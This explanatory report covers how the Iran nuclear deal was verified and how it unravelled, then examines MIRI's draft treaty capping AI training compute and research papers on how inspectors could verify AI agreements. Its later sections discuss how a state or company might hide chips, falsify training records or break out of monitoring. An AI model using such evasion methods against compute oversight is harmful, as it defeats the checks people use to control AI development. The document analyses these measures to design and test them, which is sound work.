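Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, requires it to declare its nuclear material and the designs of its plants, and inspectors check these declarations against their own measurements. In the JCPOA, Iran also agreed to apply a rule called *modified Code 3.1*, which required it to submit the design of a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. The original rule normally let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the plant.

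Between visits, the IAEA relied on cameras, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. It monitored the enrichment plants, the supply of uranium ore concentrate and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed a secret source of uranium and a secret centrifuge workshop, or a way to divert uranium and centrifuge parts without being detected.

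The IAEA could use the Additional Protocol, which entitles it to more information and wider access, for places Iran had not declared. Iran agreed to apply the protocol provisionally and to seek ratification after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Iran had begun applying the protocol provisionally in 2003 but stopped in 2006.

The JCPOA set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over inspectors' access. If the IAEA asked to see an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission, on which all eight participants sat, had seven days to decide what Iran must do, if necessary by a vote of five members. Iran then had three days to comply. The four Western governments and the European Union had enough votes to overrule Iran, Russia and China until the United States left, which reduced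 the Western side to four votes.

Critics said 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. Defenders replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. The IAEA did find uranium traces at undeclared sites (Al-Monitor, 2026), which supports the defenders where nuclear material was present. Computer work on a bomb design, or tests without uranium, would leave much less to find.

Finally, the JCPOA created a *procurement channel*. For ten years, sellers needed the Security Council's approval, on the Joint Commission's advice, to supply Iran with goods that had nuclear uses. A purchase outside the channel was itself a violation, so nobody had to prove what Iran intended to do with the goods.

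The IAEA's work under the JCPOA and the Additional Protocol cost about €10.4 million a year at 2025 prices, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

### What the IAEA found before and after 2018

From 16 January 2016 to 8 May 2019, the IAEA monitored Iran's commitments as the JCPOA provided. In that period it reported no breach of the caps on centrifuges, enrichment level or enriched uranium stockpile, but twice in 2016 it found that Iran had slightly more heavy water than the 130 tonnes allowed.

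President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year, then abandoned them in steps. On 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing all of its JCPOA commitments, including the Additional Protocol.

In June 2022 Iran removed the IAEA's JCPOA cameras and monitoring equipment. The IAEA lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it was, and concluded that it could never restore this record for centrifuges, rotors, heavy water or ore concentrate. Returning inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran presents, but they can't establish how many Iran built while the cameras were gone.

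By June 2025 Iran was far outside the caps:

| | JCPOA cap | IAEA figure, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | 6,104 | More than 20,000, many of them advanced models |
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium, by weight of uranium | About 203 kg | 9,874.9 kg |

Iran's uranium stock included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The Institute for Science and International Security had estimated in November 2024 that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium within a week, using only four groups of advanced centrifuges.

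On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The safeguards agreement is separate from the JCPOA and has no expiry date. Iran would have owed this cooperation even without the JCPOA.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month.

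### Snapback

When the JCPOA took effect, the Security Council ended the sanctions in its earlier resolutions. Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to reimpose them. The participants therefore agreed on a procedure, now called *snapback*, in which the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto brings them back.

A participant with a complaint first had to take it to the Joint Commission, and the dispute could also go to a ministers' meeting and a three-member board that gave a non-binding opinion. This process took up to 35 days unless the parties extended it. If the dispute remained and the participant considered it significant non-performance, it could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so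 Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions from returning.

The other parties could use snapback only once, because restoring sanctions would probably end the deal. Iran had declared in the text that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments.

The United States tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, but nearly all the other Security Council members replied that it had given up the right to do so when it withdrew from the deal. Britain, France and Germany began the same process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the European governments had not kept their side of the deal or followed the dispute procedure.

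The Europeans' right to use snapback was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. They offered to postpone that date if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides could not agree, so the Europeans had to choose between using snapback, their main source of leverage, and letting it lapse.

In November 2025 the IAEA's board asked the agency to report on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions of 2006 to 2010. These resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment entirely, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran is therefore formally under a stricter limit than it accepted in 2015, but the agency can't verify whether Iran is complying.

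### Inspections and talks after two wars

On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the June attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November, the day the board adopted its resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

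In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked for access but did not get it. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections.

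The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum on 17 June. Under the text in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the parties would discuss enrichment later. The United States committed to ending all its sanctions as part of a final deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route. Trump declared it over on 8 July, according to the Persian version of an IAEA report that Tabnak, an Iranian news site, published in November.

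On 9 September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. According to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States and its European partners argued that the agency's statute required the referral and that the board had already put it off for more than a year. The referral may have little practical effect. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, expected neither China nor Russia to support new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

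The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, and it urged "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This doesn't show that Iran has diverted anything. The agency has also never visited a new enrichment plant that Iran announced at Isfahan in June 2025 and doesn't know its exact location, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, which cites the Associated Press.

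Iran told the agency that inspections can't resume while the United States threatens to attack. Iran may be using the threat as an excuse, but it has a real security problem, because telling inspectors where the uranium is and letting them confirm it could help an attacker choose targets. The United States has less reason to rule out an attack while nobody can account for the uranium.

The US-Iran talks had been deadlocked for months by 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Iran was still refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad, and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports.

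### The argument over expiry dates

Critics of the 2015 deal objected that Iran only had to wait for the limits to expire. Critics in the US Congress warned that even the preliminary framework would make it easier for Iran to get the bomb, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies. The deal's preface gives them some support, since it envisages a "gradual evolution" of Iran's enrichment towards a commercial programme. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. By then Iran could have had an industrial enrichment programme, a strong economy and no sanctions. Other governments would have found it harder to act against a programme they had agreed to in writing.

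Defenders of the deal answered that Iran would not have accepted a permanent cap. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran has joined, doesn't prohibit enrichment, and Iran regarded enrichment as its right. The defenders saw the choice as fifteen years of caps or no caps at all. They added that some obligations would outlast the caps, including the ban on nuclear weapons and, if Iran ratified it, the Additional Protocol. But Iran had promised only to seek ratification, which its parliament could refuse.

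Later events give the defenders some support. Since 2018 the United States has tried harsher sanctions and two military campaigns, but Iran has still not accepted a permanent end to enrichment. Even the June 2026 memorandum did not settle the question. This doesn't prove that Iran would have refused longer caps in 2015, when it trusted the other side more and had less enriched uranium to bargain with.

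The caps never reached their expiry dates, so neither side's prediction about what would happen afterwards was tested. But the dates weakened the deal politically, because Trump gave them as one of his reasons for leaving. A supplier that expects a limit to lapse may think it has little to lose by abandoning it early.

### The limits and the bargain

The caps and inspections worked while both sides kept to the deal. The United States left first, although the IAEA had not found that Iran had broken the nuclear caps. Under American law, Trump could withdraw alone because the JCPOA was not a treaty. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, but its only real remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments. European governments wanted to preserve the trade they had promised, but they couldn't make their companies risk American penalties by doing business with Iran.

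The design of the limits still helped Iran abandon them quickly, because it had kept its old centrifuges in storage and its engineers had continued working on better ones. Iran passed the 3.67% enrichment limit in July 2019, two months after it began to pull back from the deal, and reached 60% in April 2021. Destroying the stored centrifuges would have slowed Iran, though its engineers would have kept what they had learned.

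Iran had reason to insist on keeping its centrifuges, because a US president could restore sanctions with a signature. The United States had agreed to stop applying many of its sanctions in 2016, but it would seek to repeal the relevant laws only after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Because each side could quickly return to its old position, the deal was easier to accept in 2015 but also easier to leave.

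## A draft treaty that caps AI training

Iran could quickly resume enriching uranium because it had kept its centrifuges. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity, have drafted a treaty that would prevent states from quickly resuming restricted AI training in the same way. A state that left the treaty would have to give up its AI chips, and the treaty would have no expiry date.

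*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary. A second version with different institutions, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

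The MIRI drafts forbid states to develop or deploy *artificial superintelligence*, which they define as AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can't safely test whether an AI could do that, so the drafts presume that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Almost everything else in the drafts concerns those limits.

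### The thresholds

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, up to those limits | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Only at a declared, monitored site |
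| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring at those sites |

The second row covers every model that already exists when the treaty takes effect. Anyone could keep using an open-weight model they had downloaded, but nobody could legally improve it much.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is one hundredth of the level at which the American Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They use training compute as a proxy for capability. They set the limit low because they don't know how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

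Exceptions are possible for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 16-chip limit is easier to understand as a limit on time. An H100 can perform about 1,978 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they perform

16 × 1,978 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training but would struggle to do a forbidden run. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The limit is about 253,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, which is roughly a forty-seventh of what a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The MIRI paper also limits the cluster's total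 memory, to stop people getting around the processing limit by linking many slower chips with large memories.

### Restricted research

A cap on computing power works only as long as developers can't do much more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They therefore want to restrict research too, which they acknowledge is normally a bad idea. Their draft covers four kinds of work:

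- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise get around the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort this research into *controlled* work, which governments must monitor, and *prohibited* work, which they must stop. The prohibition would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such work. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or weather models, would remain unrestricted if it doesn't advance general capabilities. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list.

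Such a ban is hard to define. A researcher often learns how much a method helps only by trying it, so a legal project can become a prohibited one partway through. The two drafts also differ on which research they restrict. The version in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies restricts every approach to AI other than machine learning, as well as anything that improves the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", which would include an engineer's work to cut a chatbot's electricity bill. The MIRI paper's wording is narrower, but someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically".

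Scher and colleagues reply that the office could rule on doubtful cases, as American officials do for nuclear secrets, and that few people would need watching. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This would probably slow large projects considerably. It would be less effective against a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that such groups are harder to detect.

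The comparison with nuclear secrets also has limits. Few civilian businesses need to know how a bomb works, while nearly every AI company wants cheaper training. US courts have never fully tested whether the Constitution allows the government to keep privately discovered nuclear information secret. The best-known case, a 1979 suit over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, ended when the government dropped it.

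### Two vetoes or fifteen votes

The two drafts give power to different states:

| | MIRI paper | Book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | United States and China at first | 15 states: 5 permanent, 10 elected |
| Decisions | Both must agree | Usually a majority |
| Approval of a training run above 10²² FLOP | Written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site | Agency's silence for 30 days counts as consent, unless it asks for more time |
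| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Both council members must agree | Majority of the council |
| Amendments | The council alone | No member state may object |

In the MIRI paper's version, a technical body led by a director-general runs the system day to day. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run their own checks.

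Scher and colleagues give the United States and China this role because both lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. Fewer decision-makers can also act faster. But either country could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The formal procedure would therefore fail in the case that matters most, a suspected secret project in either country. The other would have to rely on its intelligence services, and then on whatever pressure it could apply alone.

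In the book's version, neither Washington nor Beijing could block an inspection alone, which would make the system more useful but harder for both to accept.

### The arms control treaties behind the articles

| Subject | Main precedents |
|---|---|
| Basic prohibition (Article I) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons |
| Institutions (III) | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties on strategic arms; the IAEA's board |
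| Cap on training (IV) | Threshold Test Ban Treaty; Washington Naval Treaty; START I |
| Declared chip sites (V) | Washington Naval Treaty; START I; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Monitoring of chip production and use (VI, VII) | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty; START I; IAEA safeguards |
| Inspections and disputes (X, XI) | Chemical Weapons Convention; Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Revision and withdrawal (XIV, XV) | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions; Outer Space Treaty |

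The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the closest model for the training cap. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a proxy for limiting the development of larger warheads. States have also accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, members scrapped dozens of large warships.

The MIRI paper's draft treaty borrows the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for inspections that one member demands of another, but changes it a great deal. Under the convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the draft, every council member must agree before it goes ahead.

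No arms control treaty provides a precedent for the research restrictions. Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that made information about atomic weapons secret by default. Scher and colleagues cite the UN Charter and past attacks on the Iraqi and Iranian weapons programmes as precedents for military action against violators. They point out that precedents show only that states might accept such measures, not that the measures would work.

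### What joining would mean for a middle power

Suppose a middle power has a national data centre with 2,000 H100s, a university with another 64, and a plan to train a model in the national language. The data centre's chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in six days at half their peak 8-bit speed.

If the country joined, it would have to give the treaty's technical body a register of both clusters, with locations, serial numbers and connections, within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the data centre continuously. The university's chips would probably have to move to a larger site, where its scientists could use them over the internet. The paper is inconsistent about the deadline for this, since Article V requires all such clusters to be in declared facilities within 120 days, but an appendix allows two years to find the smallest. The country would need to give 14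 days' notice and get approval before moving any of these chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

Training the language model might take 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about three days in the data centre. The country would first have to submit its code and let officials examine its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The country could complain to the council, but only the United States and China would sit on it. The country could instead adapt an existing open model with, say, 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take about 40 minutes and need no approval.

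The country would also have to set up an agency to punish prohibited research.

In return, it could keep its chips and buy more, because the treaty presumes approval for sales between members. It would also have some assurance that its neighbours weren't secretly building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure, but no article obliges anyone to sell chips, provide models or share the profits from them. The training cap would still apply if chip sales stopped. Negotiators for a middle power would do well to ask first for a written supply commitment.

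### What refusing could bring

If the country stayed out, members would generally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could sell it other advanced chips only with authorisation and tracking. "Advanced" includes anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which chipmakers have sold since about 2011, so the rule would affect ordinary electronics as well as AI. The country could still rent monitored computing power in member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this access too.

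Members could also impose sanctions, freeze assets or refuse visas. As a last resort, Article XII lets any member take *protective actions* to stop the development of superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews an action only after it has happened, and other members promise not to retaliate. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members don't have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against those outsiders.

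If the country trained its language model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would use less compute than DeepSeek did in 2024. Under the treaty's presumption, members could still treat the run as an attempt to build superintelligence and, if other measures failed, bomb the data centre. The text arguably also covers a non-member's undeclared cluster before any forbidden training has begun.

The legal basis for using force is weak. A treaty can't impose obligations on a state that hasn't accepted it. Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and governments disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. Nobody has settled whether training a model could ever qualify. A country that joined only because members had threatened to bomb it might argue that its consent was void under the Vienna Convention's rule against coercion by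 force, although members would reply that their threat was lawful.

### Leaving, and how long the treaty lasts

Members could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests. During that year, our middle power would have to send its 2,064 chips abroad to a site the council approved, or have them permanently disabled, along with any advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it resumed forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond any they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice.

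A government should therefore treat joining as nearly irreversible. It might bring its chips under the treaty to gain access and then, when it wanted to leave, find that the treaty entitled others to take them.

The treaty has no end date. Members would meet every three years to review it, but only the council could amend it, so the United States and China could tighten or lift the limits without the others' consent. The paper suggests conditions for lifting them, including years of proven success in *alignment* (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and strong protection against misuse. None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles, so a country that accepted the cap as a temporary measure could not cite them to argue for ending it.

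### Outsiders, defectors and unequal members

Scher and colleagues accept that countries outside the treaty could carry on training AI. By their estimate, a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They rely on the chip supply to stop countries that don't join. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Taiwan could accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

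That would be a serious obstacle for most countries, but some could still use chips already in circulation. The paper estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A training run on a thousand of them in a non-member state could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days.

A member close to superintelligence might also defect. Scher and colleagues answer that defectors would not benefit, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill them too, and that the threat of military action would deter anyone who thought otherwise. Only governments that share their view of the danger would accept the first argument. A government that believed it could control the system would expect an enormous gain, and would be most tempted to defect when it was closest to success.

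The treaty's weak point is how quickly a country could break out of it. A country with 100,000 H100s that expelled its inspectors could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ in 12 days, while the Iran nuclear deal was meant to keep breakout time to at least a year. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would take far more training than that or need better algorithms first. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. The paper rejects this on the grounds that existing AI is useful and that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. It also suggests stronger safeguards that a final treaty could include, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or keeping important clusters in third countries. A middle power might gain some influence by hosting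 these clusters.

The treaty would apply the same cap on training to everyone, including the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons that the others renounce. It would still be unequal, because companies could keep running the large models they had trained before the treaty, while countries without such models could not train their own. The freeze would preserve much of the existing gap, even though the paper lists the loss of America's technological lead as one of the treaty's drawbacks.

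Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as reflecting who has power over AI, and they expect other influential countries to negotiate for seats. Negotiating may help France or India, but it offers little to a country with 2,000 chips. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

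The draft focuses on training because of a judgement, as of August 2025, that existing models weren't clearly capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. Once models can do such research, monitors must also watch what people use them for, which is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so a government considering the treaty now would need to reassess their capabilities.

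### A Narrow Path and a slower race

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group Control AI, proposes a 20-year halt to superintelligence development instead of an open-ended one. In the first phase, countries would pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence during that period. They would license large training runs and prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems. Later phases would build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and then develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control.

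The plan relies on national regulators with enough independence to stop a training run or dissolve a company. This is a poor fit for China's political system, where regulators answer to ministries and the Communist Party. Local officials may also protect AI companies because they gain from the growth and prestige. After China began a national campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. Companies might also train several models below the licensing threshold and merge them. As China learned to make enough advanced chips for itself, it would have less to lose by leaving the treaty.

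China's civil nuclear industry is a more realistic model. Its regulators aren't independent of the Party, but they have technical expertise, and the IAEA carries out inspections in the country. Treaty designers could require similar expertise and outside inspections, and offer China benefits such as chips or a leading role in joint research from the start. The MIRI paper's agreement avoids part of the problem because foreign inspectors would approve training runs on site. Its research ban would still depend on each country's own agency, where local and political pressure could cause the same problems.

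In May 2026 MIRI was still presenting the agreement as fifteen articles, with targeted cyber and military operations as a last resort. That July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a different plan, which would slow the development of superintelligence instead of halting it. The plan recommends a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that companies in several countries could keep advancing over perhaps a decade rather than a single year. Governments might accept this more easily, since none would have to give up the technology. But they would have to agree repeatedly on how fast to go, and each increase in pace would give a country that was falling behind a new reason to ask for better terms.

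## How inspectors could check limits on AI

To halt or slow the race to superintelligence, governments would need to find out what happens in each other's data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate chips, rule out large training runs and test finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than twenty methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check an agreement without the others. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and had not been formally peer reviewed. Both papers assume that the party under inspection may be a well-resourced state that wants to cheat.

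### Four things to establish

Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, a developer first declares which chips it has and what it did with them. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No one has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips large enough to break the rules.

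A violator will look for the weakest of these checks. If three would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 20% of the time, inspectors have about a 20% chance of catching a careful violator.

"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking anything much smaller would require more precise instruments and intrude more on ordinary computing.

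### The six layers

| Layer | What it records | Who must grant access | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models on the chips | Chip designer and owner | Early versions exist, probably too weak against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Data-centre operator; equipment makers for the strongest version | Analysis method unsolved |
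| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Data-centre operator | Simple sensors, unfinished analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Government and employers | Usable soon |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Government and employers | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked systems | No one | Already in use for arms control |

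The first layer relies on two security features. *Secure boot* restricts a chip to approved low-level software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of the code and data used to create each model. *Confidential Computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined secrets without either seeing the other's. These features would give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's activity, because the other layers only let them infer it from outside.

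They are also hard to trust. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data moving through a cluster, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. They can't store all the data, since a link between servers carries around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced equipment. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

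Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a related device, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG). It places a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control its connections to other chips, and an enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Although the devices would have to withstand attack by a major government, funders granted only $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and expected to spend only another $2 million to $10 million on this and similar hardware after a 2025 announcement.

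Sensors are simpler to build than taps, but inspectors might need a sensor for every chip to measure precisely, which would mean millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The last three layers depend on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a company would struggle to hide a large violation from all its staff. A whistleblower programme could let employees see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. Inspectors who interview staff may catch them contradicting one another. Both methods work less well if a small, loyal team commits the violation, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

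The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which then went to the House, would also require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A similar reward could encourage engineers to report a forbidden training run.

Intelligence agencies can investigate a state or company without its permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. A small state without such an agency might rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

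### One training run, from declaration to confirmation

Suppose that a state has 4,000 H100s in one data centre, and that an agreement requires it to account for their use every 90 days. A national AI company declares a 60-day training run at 16 bits and 40% of the chips' peak speed:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 4,000 × 5.184 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Inspectors begin with an inventory of the chips. They compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, examine a random sample of chips, and install cameras to show whether anyone removes a chip. A company with 4,000 chips has to account for 8.64 million chip-hours over 90 days.

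The company places its training code, data and regular snapshots of the model's weights in a secure facility, where software can check them without showing them to the inspectors.

*Power and network measurements* provide a separate record of chip use. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 4,000 at full load use 2.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the company declares that half of them were idle for two weeks but the meters show full load throughout, it would have to explain the discrepancy. Inspectors would also look for declared work that took longer than it should have, and for network traffic that doesn't fit the declared training.

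Next comes *partial re-computation*. Suppose the snapshots divide the run into 10,000 segments of 8.64 minutes each. The inspectors choose 60 at random, repeat each one from its opening snapshot, and compare the result with the closing snapshot. If 5% of the segments were false, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The 60 segments need 34,560 chip-hours, or 0.6% of the original run. A cluster of 100 H100s could repeat them in about two weeks.

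The results will match only approximately, because repeating a large computation on these chips doesn't always produce identical numbers. A match shows only that the declared code and data lead to the declared model. The company might have made a false record that passes the test, so inspectors need further checks. Baker and colleagues don't know which ones would be enough.

Finally, the inspectors do the *compute accounting*. The training run used 5.76 million chip-hours, and the company accounts for another 2.7 million with customers' use of older models and with maintenance. That leaves 180,000, or about 2% of the total. At the same speed, those hours could have provided

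989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 180,000 × 3,600 ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Methods that work for a cap on very large training runs may be far too imprecise for a low cap. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspectors could confirm that the company complied, despite the unexplained 2%. Under MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban the declared run outright, the unexplained 2% alone would be more than twice the limit for further training of an existing model.

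### How to protect secrets during an inspection

A company that lets a foreign government repeat part of its training run risks theft. The main proposed protection is a *trusted cluster*, which the two sides control jointly. The inspectors supply the chips, guard them and run the tests. The inspected party controls the room, blocks wired and radio communication, watches the operators and searches them when they leave. The cluster can take in a lot of information but releases only a small result.

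Limiting the size of the results that inspectors take out can keep them from copying a model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 5.4 × 10¹² bits at 8 bits each. If inspectors could take out 1,000 bits a day, they would need more than 14 million years to copy it. A useful training trick might fit into far fewer bits, so the inspected party would also want to check what the results contain.

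The taps and sensors need similar precautions, since either side could hide spying equipment in them. The two governments could agree on one simple, published design, watch the factory make the devices, and take a random sample of them apart.

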